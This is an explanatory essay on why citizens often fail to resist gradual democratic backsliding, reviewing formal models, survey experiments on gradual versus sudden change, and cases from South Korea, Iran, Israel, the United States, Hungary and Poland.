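When uncertainty keeps citizens from acting, it can help to agree on red lines in advance. Opposition parties, unions and churches could announce, for example, that they will all call a strike if the government changes who counts the ballots. This would make a dull administrative change a trigger event that voters must not let pass. Monitors trusted by supporters of both main parties could then confirm that the government had crossed the line. When the problem is free-riding, the remedy is organizations with paid staff who keep track of the rules so that ordinary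 citizens don't have to. None of this would help much with voters who knowingly consent, because they need a challenger they can bear to vote for.

In the model by Chiopris and colleagues, red lines strict enough to expose a closet autocrat also stop an honest leader from carrying out reforms that voters want. Warnings can also backfire, because telling people that a government has rigged the vote can destroy their collective efficacy. Somer and McCoy report that Venezuela's opposition denounced the result of the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent and then struggled to motivate its own supporters to vote in local elections later that year. Turkish opposition politicians have tended to avoid this problem by insisting in public that they can win, while admitting in private how unfair the contest has become.

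### The payoffs behind the results

One objection to such models is that their builders can choose whatever numbers produce the result, and the two at issue in the original examples were not measured. The conditional defender needs to be 75 percent sure of a crowd only because she loses 3 points if the protest fails. If she lost half a point, she would need to be only a third sure, and she would march against the thirtieth rule. Similarly, if each mild step were four times as likely from an autocrat, her suspicion would reach 64 percent after the second step, in time to act.

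Published models with different assumptions also reach opposite conclusions about political polarization. In Svolik's model, it helps a leader who manipulates elections, because voters with extreme views put up with cheating to get the policies they want. In Grillo and Prato's model, it can discourage a leader from undermining democracy. The leader frightens voters with a power grab, then backs down and benefits from their relief, but this works less well on voters who care mostly about policy.

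Grillo and colleagues reply that these disagreements are informative. Results depend on what the leader wants to gain and who can stop the leader, and researchers can check both in a real country. But of the 37 empirical papers on backsliding that the review classified, only 11 cited models whose assumptions matched their own design. The models therefore show that clear-headed citizens could fail to stop an autocrat, but not how often this explains what real citizens do.

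Researchers can test whether uncertainty or consent explains voters' support for a leader by observing how voters respond when the leader commits a plain violation. Those who were only unsure should turn against the leader, while those who had knowingly consented should mostly stay loyal.

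## Experiments on gradual and sudden change

People who worry about diffuse threats often mention the frog that supposedly stays in the pot because the water heats slowly. The models of clear-headed voters similarly predict a weaker reaction to gradual change, because small steps give citizens weak evidence about their leader and no obvious moment to act together. Several recent experiments test this prediction. The climate experiments test whether people can see a trend in front of them, while the democracy experiments test how people judge each step after someone tells them about it.

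### One trend drawn in two ways

Princeton, New Jersey, has had no dramatic climate disasters, but its lake went several winters in a row without freezing, and residents missed the skating. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts how this led the research team to wonder whether a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, might make warming easier to notice than a temperature record.

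In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested the idea on 799 people. Some participants saw a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two records to correlate equally strongly with time. Everyone then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

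People who saw the lake record rated the impact higher than people who saw temperatures (Cohen's d = 0.40, confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The researchers got similar results with real lake and temperature records.

A hypothetical lake shows how this could happen. Its chance of freezing falls by one percentage point a year, from 90 percent to 10 percent over eighty years, so it should freeze in about 16 of the first twenty winters and 4 of the last twenty. The decline is equally gradual throughout, but a reader sees a lake that used to freeze and now doesn't, and looks for the year when that changed. A temperature graph for the same place shows only a small, uneven rise each decade.

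Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of a sudden shift, and their computer modelling supported the explanation. In follow-up experiments, they asked 398 people whether they noticed a shift in the data and which year it came. People who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to see a shift, and they agreed more about when it happened. Diffuse threats lack a clear date, but this format led people to see something close to one in the same gradual trend.

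The break may not explain the whole effect. The researchers note that a frozen lake may be more emotionally meaningful and easier to understand than a temperature curve. They measured people's views of the town, not whether those people would act on climate change.

Describing a change as sudden seems to have less effect than drawing it that way. In *Tipping points ahead?*, 381 people read accounts of either steady or abrupt climate change in the future. Those who read about abrupt change did not see climate change as more catastrophic than the others did. The data were about 71 times more likely if the descriptions had no effect than if they had one. Participants expected the harm to build up over a long period, whichever account they had read. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different judgements, but campaigners can't assume that the term "tipping point"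 will have the same effect as the picture of the lake.

A campaigner in the country of forty rules could try a chart like the lake graph, marking for each year whether the top court ruled against the government. A change in those marks might be easier to notice than a drop from 7.1 to 6.9 in a score for the quality of democracy, which looks like noise. The idea seems untested, and campaigners would need to choose the measure fairly, since a critic can find some yes-or-no measure that makes almost any government look bad.

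### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

A graph shows eighty years at once, but people live through them one at a time and may compare each year only with the last few. Moore and colleagues studied this in 2019 using social media posts. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* reports that they found extreme temperatures were becoming less notable and that people's idea of normal weather adjusted over about five years.

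Suppose temperatures rise by 0.03 degrees a year, and people treat the average of the previous five years as normal. Each year is then 0.09 degrees warmer than normal. After fifty years the climate has warmed by 1.5 degrees, but the latest year still seems only 0.09 degrees warmer than normal.

Moore and colleagues also found that negative feelings did not fade as the weather came to seem normal. People can therefore stop talking about a harm that still hurts them as much as before. If something similar happens in politics, silence about an old rule would be poor evidence that people have accepted it.

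Ideas of normal politics may not reset at the same speed. If they did, then after the forty rules had arrived over six years, the voter would be comparing her country with one that already had twenty of them, so the change would look half as large as it was. If the government had spread the rules over twenty years, the change would look like only six rules. A government that moved slowly enough could hide almost all of the change from a voter with a five-year memory, unless someone kept a record of the rules.

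When a change spans generations, younger people may have no memory of earlier conditions. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* reviews studies of how people of different ages perceive changes in their environment. In Alaska, the share of people who saw water quality and supply getting worse was over 70 percent lower among younger generations than older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference between generations, and older people may misremember the past.

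A sudden event does not necessarily change what people believe about a gradual trend. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey of 1,605 people about the weather in 2022. Those exposed to more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say that daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years, although each extra day moved their answers by less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale. The record days had no clear effect on belief in climate change, so people did not appear to treat the heat as evidence of a larger trend.

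### Judging a rule before anyone abuses it

Clayton tested whether people see danger in an action that lays the groundwork for seizing power before anyone has used it to do so. In August 2022, the study had 2,914 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read about a new measure in another state.

In the groundwork version, the party in control of the state legislature had passed a law allowing the legislature to review the counting of ballots and accept or reject the results. Clayton modelled the law on a bill introduced in Arizona that year. Another group read the same text and then read that the party lost the following election, claimed with very little evidence that it was rigged, rejected the results and called a new vote. A control group read about a measure that did not threaten democracy.

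| What respondents read | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported what the party did |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral measure | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| The groundwork action | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The groundwork action and the power grab | 75.1% | About a third |

These figures average over versions about the respondent's own party and versions about the other party, so they don't isolate the effect of partisan loyalty. Respondents also reported less fear and anger about the groundwork action than about the power grab. If those feelings help people act, a groundwork action could weaken the caring step as well as the judging step.

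Clayton concludes that citizens have a weak ability to anticipate power grabs. But about two-thirds of the total rise in alarm, 21 of 31 percentage points, came from a dull ballot-counting rule that nobody had yet abused. A law that might lead to a stolen election is also less dangerous than one that already has, so voters who find it less threatening aren't necessarily mistaken. To show that they are, researchers would need to compare how often such laws end in a power grab with how often voters expect them to.

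The 64.8 percent figure may also overstate how many people responded to the particular danger of the groundwork action. More than four in ten people saw a threat even in the neutral measure, so some of those who objected to the groundwork action would probably have objected to almost anything a legislature did. The 21-point difference between the two figures is a better estimate.

People who did well on a five-question politics quiz and people who did badly found the groundwork action about equally threatening, although the high scorers distinguished it more sharply from the power grab. College graduates and non-graduates reacted similarly to both actions. Clayton suggests that knowledge of how democracies erode might matter more than general civics knowledge. We can't tell from these results how judges or political journalists would have reacted.

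Clayton described these experiments in a working paper and continued the project in a 2024 Stanford dissertation, but does not appear to have published them in a journal.

### When a politician explains the rule

Governments usually give a reason for a new rule. In a second experiment, with 2,694 Americans, Clayton added a statement from a lawmaker defending the ballot-counting law. Without the statement, 68 percent saw a threat and 34 percent supported the law. When the lawmaker promised that the law would help prevent voter fraud, 53 percent saw a threat and 49 percent supported it. A promise to protect voting rights had a similar effect, with 55 percent seeing a threat and 43 percent supporting the law. The few sentences about voter fraud lowered the share who saw a threat by 15 points, more than the power grab had raised it in the first experiment.

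Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, used a more realistic text than Clayton's and found much smaller effects. Just before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a mock news article about a law that let a state official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. Unlike Clayton's text, the article quoted an opposing politician and a non-partisan group, who both condemned the law. In some versions, the party behind the law claimed a mandate from the voters, and in others it accused its rivals of threatening democracy. Neither argument changed support for the law, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 12 percent of a standard deviation.

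They then tested similar arguments on 2,000 people in Poland, this time about political control of public television. Respondents who had missed the main details had to read the article again. Accusing the other side raised support by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and claiming a mandate had no clear effect.

The American result contradicts Clayton less than it seems to. Clayton's most effective justification was preventing fraud, and Bor and Mazepus gave every respondent that justification, including those in the comparison group, by asking about a "bill passed to prevent fraud in elections". The critics in the article may also have cancelled out some of the reassurance. If so, a government's explanations would work best where it has already silenced its critics.

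### Six steps in four orders

Yeung designed an experiment to reflect how voters in a backsliding country see their leader act repeatedly and can change their minds. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans imagined a governor of their own state who belonged to their party and shared their policy views, which held partisan loyalty roughly fixed. They read about six actions by the governor, set three months apart. After each one, they said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which can end an official's term early.

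Yeung chose the violations after asking 1,568 other Americans how harmful various actions were to democracy. From most to least harmful, they were:

1. Proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that the governor's party has more control over elections.
2. Signing a new map of electoral districts that gives the governor's party extra seats despite falling support.
3. Ruling by executive order when opposing legislators don't pass the laws the governor wants.
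4. Banning rallies in the state capital by extremists from the opposing party.
5. Supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates.
6. Barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan organizations that help run elections.

One group read these from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and a third in an order with no clear trend. The fourth group read about six controversial actions that broke no democratic principle, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the state budget.

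Yeung compared the groups by their hazard, the chance that someone who has not yet voted for removal does so at the next step. Compared with the governor who committed no violations, the hazard was 37 percent higher when severity rose, 43 percent higher when it was scattered and 81 percent higher when it fell. People therefore turned against the governor soonest when the worst violation came first, with a hazard 32 percent higher than when it came last. Yeung had expected rising severity to protect the governor best, but the scattered order did about as well. A government may therefore not need to plan carefully how it escalates its abuses.

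When the governor began with the worst violation, 52 percent voted for removal at once, enough to win a recall, compared with 30 percent when the governor began with the mildest. In the mildest-first group, only 46 percent had voted for removal at least once by the second step, so the delay would have let the governor survive both votes. But the gap had closed by the end, when only 18 to 19 percent of each of the three groups that read about violations had never voted for removal. The 32 percent figure averages over this change.

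Starting with mild steps therefore gave the governor more time but did not win over more people in the long run. How much that time helps depends on what the governor can do with it. In the experiment, respondents could remove the governor as easily after the sixth step as after the first, but a real ruling party might control the vote count by then.

The order of violations could matter even if respondents judged every step correctly. Someone who decides to remove any governor whose violations add up to a certain amount of harm will reach that point sooner if the worst violation comes first. Yeung also suggests that a severe first step may affect how people see later ones. A leader who hoped to shock voters early and then look moderate by comparison would have struggled here, because many respondents had turned against the governor before the milder steps came.

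The experiment doesn't directly compare gradual and sudden change, because all the governors acted in six steps. No participant read about a governor who committed all six violations on the same day or sent soldiers into the legislature. The violations were also fairly similar in severity. In the earlier survey, people rated the mildest 50 and the worst 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment is good evidence that order matters even when the steps differ modestly in severity, but it doesn't measure how much more strongly people resist a sudden, open attack than a gradual one.

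The experiment may also make Americans look more watchful than they are. Sixty percent of those who read about the merely controversial governor voted for removal at least once, so six chances to vote produced many removal votes without any threat to democracy. The violations raised that share by about 21 percentage points. Respondents also gave up nothing by voting in a survey and did not have to live under the replacement.

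### Giving up one principle at a time

The resistance a leader meets may also depend on which principles people would lose and how many at once. In 2024, political scientists asked about 12,900 people in the United Kingdom, Spain, Poland, Hungary, Sweden, Portugal and Israel to compare imaginary countries. The countries differed in how much respondents would earn there, whether elections were free and whether the government censored critical media. They also differed in whether opponents could demonstrate and whether the government obeyed the courts, answered to parliament and followed the law. Each person rated ten countries, which let the researchers estimate how much extra income would make up for losing each principle.

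Respondents in every country valued free elections most. The average respondent would have needed an income rise of 60 percent in Portugal and 197 percent in Sweden to accept losing them. Respondents would have given up other principles for much smaller rises. Israelis would have given up parliamentary oversight for a rise of 13 percent, and Spaniards for 43 percent.

The researchers then simulated how large a rise would persuade a majority to accept several losses together. In most of the countries, a rise of about 50 percent was enough for a majority to give up any one principle other than free elections. For the courts, parliamentary oversight and the rule of law together, the rise had to be between 75 and 135 percent in Hungary, Israel, Portugal and Poland, and about 260 percent in Spain and Sweden. In all seven countries, people would have required a larger rise to give up all five other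 principles at once than to give up free elections. The researchers conclude that a leader will meet less resistance by dismantling the five one by one.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment does, because no respondent lost one principle after another. The researchers calculated the combined losses from each person's reactions to the separate ones, so it follows almost by arithmetic that five losses require more compensation than one. If a voter wants an extra 30 percent of the average income for each of five principles, she wants 150 percent in total whether the government takes them all at once or one a year. Going slowly saves the government money only if she stops counting earlier losses and wants compensation for just the latest one. The experiment did not test whether people do that, though the work on weather suggests that they might.

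The exact prices also mean little. Nobody received any money, and the amounts would probably have changed if the countries had also differed in other ways, such as climate. Some respondents may not have realized that parliamentary oversight is related to democracy. The ranking is more informative, since elections came first everywhere. It suggests that, of the forty rules, voters would most resist the one about who counts the ballots if they understood it, and that the government has good reason to start with rules affecting things that respondents priced lower.

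### Violations that are plain or real

Gradualness cannot explain every weak reaction, because many people also accept violations that are sudden and obvious. Shortly before the October 2023 election, researchers in Poland asked supporters of the two main parties to imagine an election that their party had unexpectedly lost and in which observers had found no large-scale irregularities. About 40 percent of those with average loyalty to their party favoured cancelling the result and voting again.

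The same researchers had asked Poles about national security in November 2022, during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fewer than a quarter of typical supporters would back the sale of an important port to a Chinese investor, even if their own party supported it. The researchers suggest that people may see damage to democracy as delayed and indirect, but threats to security as immediate and concrete.

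This would fit the idea that diffuse harms move people less, but the two questions differed in other ways. A new election could give the respondents' party another chance to win, while selling a port offered them little. The researchers also ask readers not to compare the two results directly.

Nearly all these experiments use invented leaders and events, which may make people look more principled than they are. *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality* (2026) compared support for hypothetical violations with support for real ones in the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. Support for the real violations was substantially higher, so more than 19 percent of voters might have kept supporting a governor they knew and liked. But support for the real violations was easier to change, so experiments with invented leaders may underestimate how much a good argument can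 reduce support.

### Teaching people to recognize slow erosion

If people judge groundwork actions too leniently, explaining to them how democracies erode might help. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cracks in the System* with 1,175 adults in Hungary, where the government had been weakening democratic checks for more than a decade. One group read about how authoritarian rule builds up through censorship, loyal appointments and small signs of fear. Another read about how such rule begins to fail, as when insiders defect and the public starts to laugh at propaganda. A third read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea as if to a younger person and rated five statements, such as "Independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests."

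The researchers had predicted that the text about gradual erosion would make people more sensitive to such statements than the text about collapse, but its effect was smaller. Reading about collapse lowered agreement with the statements by 0.29 standard deviations and raised the sense that they threatened democracy by 0.30. The text about gradual erosion changed these by 0.10 and 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero, although it slightly raised moral outrage. Neither text clearly changed support for a real bill to restrict foreign-funded civic groups and independent media.

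Orosz and colleagues suspect that Hungarians had already heard a lot about erosion and learned little from hearing about it again. The text about collapse may also have given them some hope that things could change. Similarly, a message about successful campaigns did well in the American climate trial, but Orosz and colleagues did not test hope separately.

Clayton got more encouraging results in the United States. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Educating Citizens about Democratic Backsliding Increase Engagement with Democracy?*, Clayton tested explanations of backsliding in a national survey, a civic leadership programme and short social media videos. The explanations generally raised awareness of threats and engagement with democracy, but the team had trouble getting social media users to pay attention to the videos.

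That difficulty is easy to miss in the other experiments, because respondents had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. Even so, when Bor and Mazepus asked their American respondents which party had passed the election law in the article they had just read, only 56 percent answered correctly. If everyone who didn't know guessed at random among the three options, only about a third knew the answer.

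## When people did and did not mobilize against lost freedoms

People who protest outside an experiment can lose a day's pay or their lives. The table sorts six real episodes by whether each had an identified victim at the start and whether it had a trigger event.

| Episode | Identified victim at the start? | Trigger event? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, December 2024 | No | Yes, a declaration of martial law | Parliament ended martial law within hours and later impeached the president |
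| United States, 2013 (Snowden disclosures) | No | Yes, the publication of secret documents | Small protests; Congress ended one programme in 2015 |
| Iran, 2022 | Yes, Mahsa Amini | Yes, her death | Nationwide protests; the government crushed them |
| Israel, 2023 | No | Partly: an announced plan and scheduled votes | Months of mass protest; most of the plan stalled that year |
| United States, 2025–26 ("No Kings") | No single one | Partly: dates that organizers chose | Rallies of millions; effect on policy unclear |
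| Hungary, 2010–26 | No | No, for most of the period | Protest rarely stopped the changes; voters removed the government after 16 years |

Some of these labels are debatable, and six well-known cases can't establish what causes mobilization. But they can rule out simple claims, such as that people march only when there is a victim.

### Martial law in Seoul and secret files in Washington

At 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. According to ANU's *To Save A Country* (2025), Yoon's government banned protests, ordered the arrest of rival politicians and sent more than 1,500 soldiers to the National Assembly with helicopters and at least 9,000 bullets. Thousands of citizens also went to the Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the perimeter wall and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. It ended at 4:30 a.m., about six hours after it began, according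 to the encyclopedia article *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*.

Few South Koreans could have missed President Yoon's declaration of martial law. The Korea Times (2024) reports that citizens and parliamentary aides filmed the soldiers on their phones, and that more than 2.38 million people watched live as the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, climbed the National Assembly's wall. The broadcasts helped make the crisis common knowledge. The Star's *K-pop, carols, guillotines at South Korea impeachment protests* (2024) describes demonstrations by tens of thousands of people on December 7. A week later, parliament impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, according to Human Rights Watch's *In South Korea, Democracy and Human Rights Prevail* (2024).

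The crowd on the first night was small for a city of more than nine million, and it did not end martial law by itself. The constitution allowed a majority of lawmakers to do that, and the opposition already had a majority. Impeachment needed 200 votes and the opposition held 192 seats, so it also needed votes from Yoon's party. Michigan Public (2025) reports that on the first anniversary Lee, by then president, praised ordinary citizens for helping to thwart the power grab, but as a politician he had good reason to thank voters.

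Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* (2025) attributes the response to the country's bloody history. Soldiers enforcing martial law had killed protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980, so many people already knew what martial law could mean. This may be one reason South Koreans protested when Chileans in 1973 had not. Another is that Yoon's soldiers did not open fire.

In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Almost nobody could show that the agency had used the records against them, so the story had no named victim. Street protest was limited, and one of the largest rallies, in Washington that October, drew a few thousand people.

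Many Americans did not object. The Pew Research Center found that June that 56 percent considered tracking phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. By January 2014, though, 53 percent told Pew they disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data, and there was still no mass protest. Neither question covered whether people thought they could change anything, so the polls don't show how many of those who disapproved felt powerless.

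The disclosures also gave people no deadline for acting. In Seoul, lawmakers had to reach the chamber that night, whereas the NSA had been collecting records for years and would still be doing so the following month. The disclosures still had an effect despite the weak response in the streets. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after lawsuits and lobbying.

### One death in Tehran

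In 2022, Iranians mobilized after a specific event with an identifiable victim. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2024) describes how the morality police arrested Jina Mahsa Amini, a young Kurdish woman, outside a Tehran metro station on September 13 because they judged her headscarf "improper". She collapsed 26 minutes after reaching the detention centre and died three days later. The investigators concluded that violence in custody had led to her death. Protests began the day she died and spread across the country under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom".

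Security forces fired on the protesters. According to a credible count, 551 people had died by September 2023, including as many as 68 children, and some human rights groups estimated that the authorities had detained up to 60,000 people. Street protests had largely died down by the time the investigators reported in early 2024, although other forms of defiance continued. A year later, Iran HRM (2025) reported a warning from the same UN mission that the government was still increasing its restrictions on women and girls.

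Amini's death gave Iranians an identifiable victim, a culprit in uniform and a date. But the UN investigators also describe a long history of protest in Iran and say the protesters had many other grievances. The next major wave of protest began without a named victim. According to International IDEA's *Iran*, shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar closed their businesses on December 28, 2025, over inflation and the collapse of the currency. Students, workers and retirees joined them, and the strike grew into nationwide protests against the government in which at least 6,000 people died.

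Heiran-Nia (2026) notes that the bazaar had not set off widespread unrest since the 1979 revolution. A collapsing currency hurts almost everyone within the same few weeks. People know that they and their neighbours have lost something, so economic pain may largely substitute for a victim and a trigger event in mobilizing them.

### Deaths that few people marched for

Amini became famous because people protested after her death. On October 1, 2023, Armita Garavand, a schoolgirl of 16 or 17, fell unconscious at a Tehran metro station, reportedly after an enforcer of the headscarf law assaulted her. She died four weeks later. The city, the law and the kind of victim were the same as in Amini's case, but Nelson (2023) observed in *2nd Iranian woman dies over hejab* that the public outcry was smaller after Garavand's death.

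The authorities may have learned from the first case, since Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that security forces stopped people from recording at the hospital. Iranians had also just seen how dangerous marching could be. Two deaths are too few to tell these explanations apart, but they show that a victim and a date are not always enough to mobilize people.

For *Dying for a cause—alone?*, Biggs searched four decades of newspapers and newswires for people who had taken their own lives, or tried to, as an act of protest. He found 533 cases between 1963 and 2002, most of which had little or no effect. A handful, including the deaths of the Buddhist monk Thich Quang Duc in Saigon in 1963 and Jan Palach in Prague in 1969, drew tens of thousands of mourners, and people still revered the dead decades later. Studying only famous cases like these would give the false impression that such a death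 reliably starts a movement.

If that handful were ten, it would be about one case in fifty. Biggs estimates the true total was between 800 and 3,000. The cases newspapers missed probably had the least effect, so the real proportion is likely to be lower.

Publicity and organization helped determine which self-immolations became famous. The leaders of Quang Duc's movement understood the Western media and arranged as much coverage as possible, and an American reporter's photograph of his death went around the world. In 1965, Alice Herz became the first American to die by self-immolation over the Vietnam War, but she did it on a Detroit street corner, far from the national media, and her death had little effect.

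According to *Contested Killings*, just under a thousand people a year died in encounters with police in the United States between 2015 and 2019, and only some of those deaths set off protests. The study found that a killing raised voter turnout nearby, and raised it more when the case was trending on Google. But *Officer-Involved Killings and the Repression of Protest*, published in Urban Affairs Review, reports that living near a killing made no difference to whether most people protested. Among young Black people, the killing of a Black person in their community could reduce protest, unless the victim had posed no threat to the police.

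Some evidence points the other way. Williamson and Trump found in *Black Lives Matter* that protests in 2014 and 2015 were more likely in places where the police had previously killed more Black people. Repeated deaths may build up a grievance that leads to protest after one widely reported case, though these places may also have already had more activists.

The same bias affects any list of national episodes, including the six in the table. Somebody has to notice an erosion of freedom before anyone can write about it, so cases that people overlooked completely are the most likely to be missing.

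### A court reform that filled the streets

The 2023 protests in Israel suggest that people will march over an abstraction. On January 4 the government presented a plan to weaken the courts that would have given politicians control over appointing judges. Nobody had yet lost a job, a vote or a relative because of it. *The Opposition to the Judicial Overhaul* (Lief, Deitch and colleagues, 2023) reports that opponents had held 1,816 demonstrations in about 200 places by late September. Police figures put total attendance at more than seven million, counting people again each time they came.

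Surveys show better how many individuals took part. The Israel Democracy Institute's *21% of Israelis Have Taken Part in an Act of Protest* (2023) put the share of Israelis who had protested at 13 percent in January, 18.5 percent in February and 21 percent in March. Israel National News reported 23 percent from another of the institute's surveys. Older people were the most active. By July, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, 37 percent of Jewish Israelis aged 55 and over had taken part, compared with 18 percent of those aged 18 to 34. The July figures include people who only signed a petition. Even so, participation was far above the few percent of a population that Klandermans considers usual for mass mobilization.

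The plan was abstract, but the Israeli government announced it all at once. Reader Supported News' *Israel's Transformative Protest Movement* argues that announcing such sweeping changes within a week of taking office united a fragmented opposition. Israelis could read about the plan before any of it became law. Each bill also needed several votes in parliament, which gave opponents a series of deadlines. The same changes might have met much less resistance if the government had introduced them one by one over six years, though this can't be tested.

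In late March the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, triggered protests by firing the defence minister, who had criticized the plan. According to The New Republic, 700,000 people took to the streets spontaneously. Netanyahu suspended the legislation the next day, as unions went on strike. The split in the government, the protests and the strike all came within about a day of each other, so it is hard to say which of them led him to suspend it.

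The New Republic describes hundreds of active groups behind the crowd and donations of more than $13.5 million. In Stanford CDDRL's *Inside Israel's Protest Headquarters* (2026), three founders of the movement explain how they organized hundreds of thousands of people without a single leader.

Some opponents could also withhold work that the state needed. According to Democratic Erosion (2025), more than 300 military doctors and 750 special-operations reservists pledged not to serve if the plan went ahead. Shuman, Cohen-Eick and colleagues (*Evidence for the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Disruptive Protests*) surveyed 1,004 Israelis four times as the movement turned to roadblocks and strikes, and concluded that disruption helped the movement. But in the survey that Israel National News reported, 44 percent of the Israelis polled thought the protests had delayed the plan only to a small extent.

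In July 2023 parliament did pass one part of the plan, a law that stopped judges from overturning government decisions for being unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024 by 8 votes to 7. By then the Hamas attack of October 7 and the war that followed had drawn attention away from the issue. The attack was a concrete event, with a date and many named victims, yet Shinar (2024) found little protest in the months after it. In *Constitutional Overhaul, the War in Gaza, and the Puzzle of Civic Mobilization*, he asks why the dispute over the courts had produced so much more.

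In March 2025, while the country was still at war, parliament passed a revised version of the change to how judges are appointed, due to take effect under the next parliament. This fits the idea that a government meets less resistance when it makes changes one at a time, but the war had also changed many other things.

### A slogan about kings

The "No Kings" protests in the United States had a theme as abstract as that of the protests in Israel. Organizers framed them as a "national resistance to tyranny" and made no specific policy demands (Brechenmacher and Joshi, 2026, *Protests Like No Kings Can Only Go So Far to Stem Authoritarianism*). They estimated that more than 5 million people joined the first round in June 2025 and 7 million the second in October (Fortune, 2026). They estimated that more than 8 million people joined over 3,300 events on March 28, 2026 (Education International,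 2026, *Educators join millions for day of mass protest against the Trump Administration*).

Those counts may be too high, though even the lower estimates are large for the United States. Morris (2025), in *Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever*, estimated the October crowd at 5 million from crowdsourced reports, with an upper bound of 6.5 million. For June, Occupy SF's *Were the No Kings protests the largest single-day demonstration in American history?* quotes a political scientist who cited 1.8 percent of American adults, and a Crowd Counting Consortium warning that a proper tally would take time.

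The organizers chose those three dates, the first of which was President Trump's birthday, and announced them in advance. A well-known organization can evidently draw a crowd on a date it chooses, without waiting for a trigger event. The organizers also spread the rallies over so many towns that few people had to travel far. One took place in Driggs, Idaho, which has fewer than 2,000 residents and is in a state that Trump had won with 66 percent of the vote.

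It's less clear that the theme brought people out. In the days before the first round, immigration raids in Los Angeles had set off protests and Trump had sent in the National Guard. By March 2026 marchers were also objecting to masked immigration agents and a war with Iran. On stage in Minnesota, Bruce Springsteen lamented the deaths of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot in Minneapolis that January. Those deaths came too late to explain the first two rounds, but the raids might help explain them. "No Kings" may have served as a shared label for many concrete grievances rather than persuading millions of people to march for the separation of powers.

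The marchers were also mostly people who already opposed the president. Brechenmacher and Joshi cite polling from the first two rounds in which over 90 percent of protesters identified as left-leaning and had voted Democrat in 2024. Just under half of Americans approved of the protests at least somewhat, but only 9.5 percent of those who approved were Republicans. In South Korea, about seven in ten people supported Yoon's impeachment, including many conservatives. A blatant violation seems to have turned some of Yoon's own side against him, which the American protests have not yet done to the president on any scale.

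### Sixteen years in Hungary

Of the six cases, Hungary comes closest to the country of forty rules. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (Friesen and Riedl, 2025) lists 96 separate attacks on democracy under this government. The attacks came fastest in Orbán's first term and then tailed off. Hungarians could not stop this burst of legal changes because parliament would pass whatever the government wanted. Gradual change therefore explains less about Hungary than one might expect.

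Protest sometimes worked when an issue would cost people money. In October 2014, the Hungarian government dropped a planned tax on internet use within days of large marches. In 2017, tens of thousands marched against a law aimed at the Central European University, but the university still had to move most of its teaching to Vienna.

Hungarians voted Orbán out on April 12, 2026. Preliminary results gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party 53 percent of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, on a record turnout of 79.5 percent, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Fidesz had redesigned the electoral system in a way that favoured the largest party. Tisza was the first party other than Fidesz to benefit, and its narrow majority of votes became more than two-thirds of the seats.

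Explanations of the result from the weeks after the election focus more on daily life than on constitutional law. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?* (2026) puts economic discontent first. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) also points to years of corruption allegations, strained ties with the European Union and a newly unified opposition. 2 News (2026) reports that Magyar, a former Orbán loyalist, campaigned against corruption and on everyday matters such as health care. Ésik (2026) credits the result to a rural campaign that won over former Orbán voters. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) cautions that it remains to be seen how far voters rejected Orbán's model of government.

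Magyar's rise also had a trigger. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that their president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. She resigned, and Magyar broke publicly with the government. The scandal was easy to understand and had real victims, but it had little to do with the rules that had kept Fidesz in power.

So Hungarians ended sixteen years of backsliding without necessarily becoming alarmed about the rules themselves. This is partly good news for anyone worried about diffuse threats, because a government that erodes freedom may also run the economy badly or steal, and voters notice that. But this helps only while the government can still lose an election, and it would not have helped against a government that was competent and popular.

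Poland shows how an abstract loss can later harm particular people. From 2015 the governing party took control of the constitutional court, and in 2020 that court banned most abortions. Many young women who had never followed the dispute over judicial appointments could now see what the new judges had done, and mass protests broke out. Brechenmacher and Joshi describe how civic groups then ran turnout campaigns aimed at the young people who had driven the protests, including events in small towns that national campaigns often neglected. The government lost its majority in 2023.

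### What predicts successful resistance

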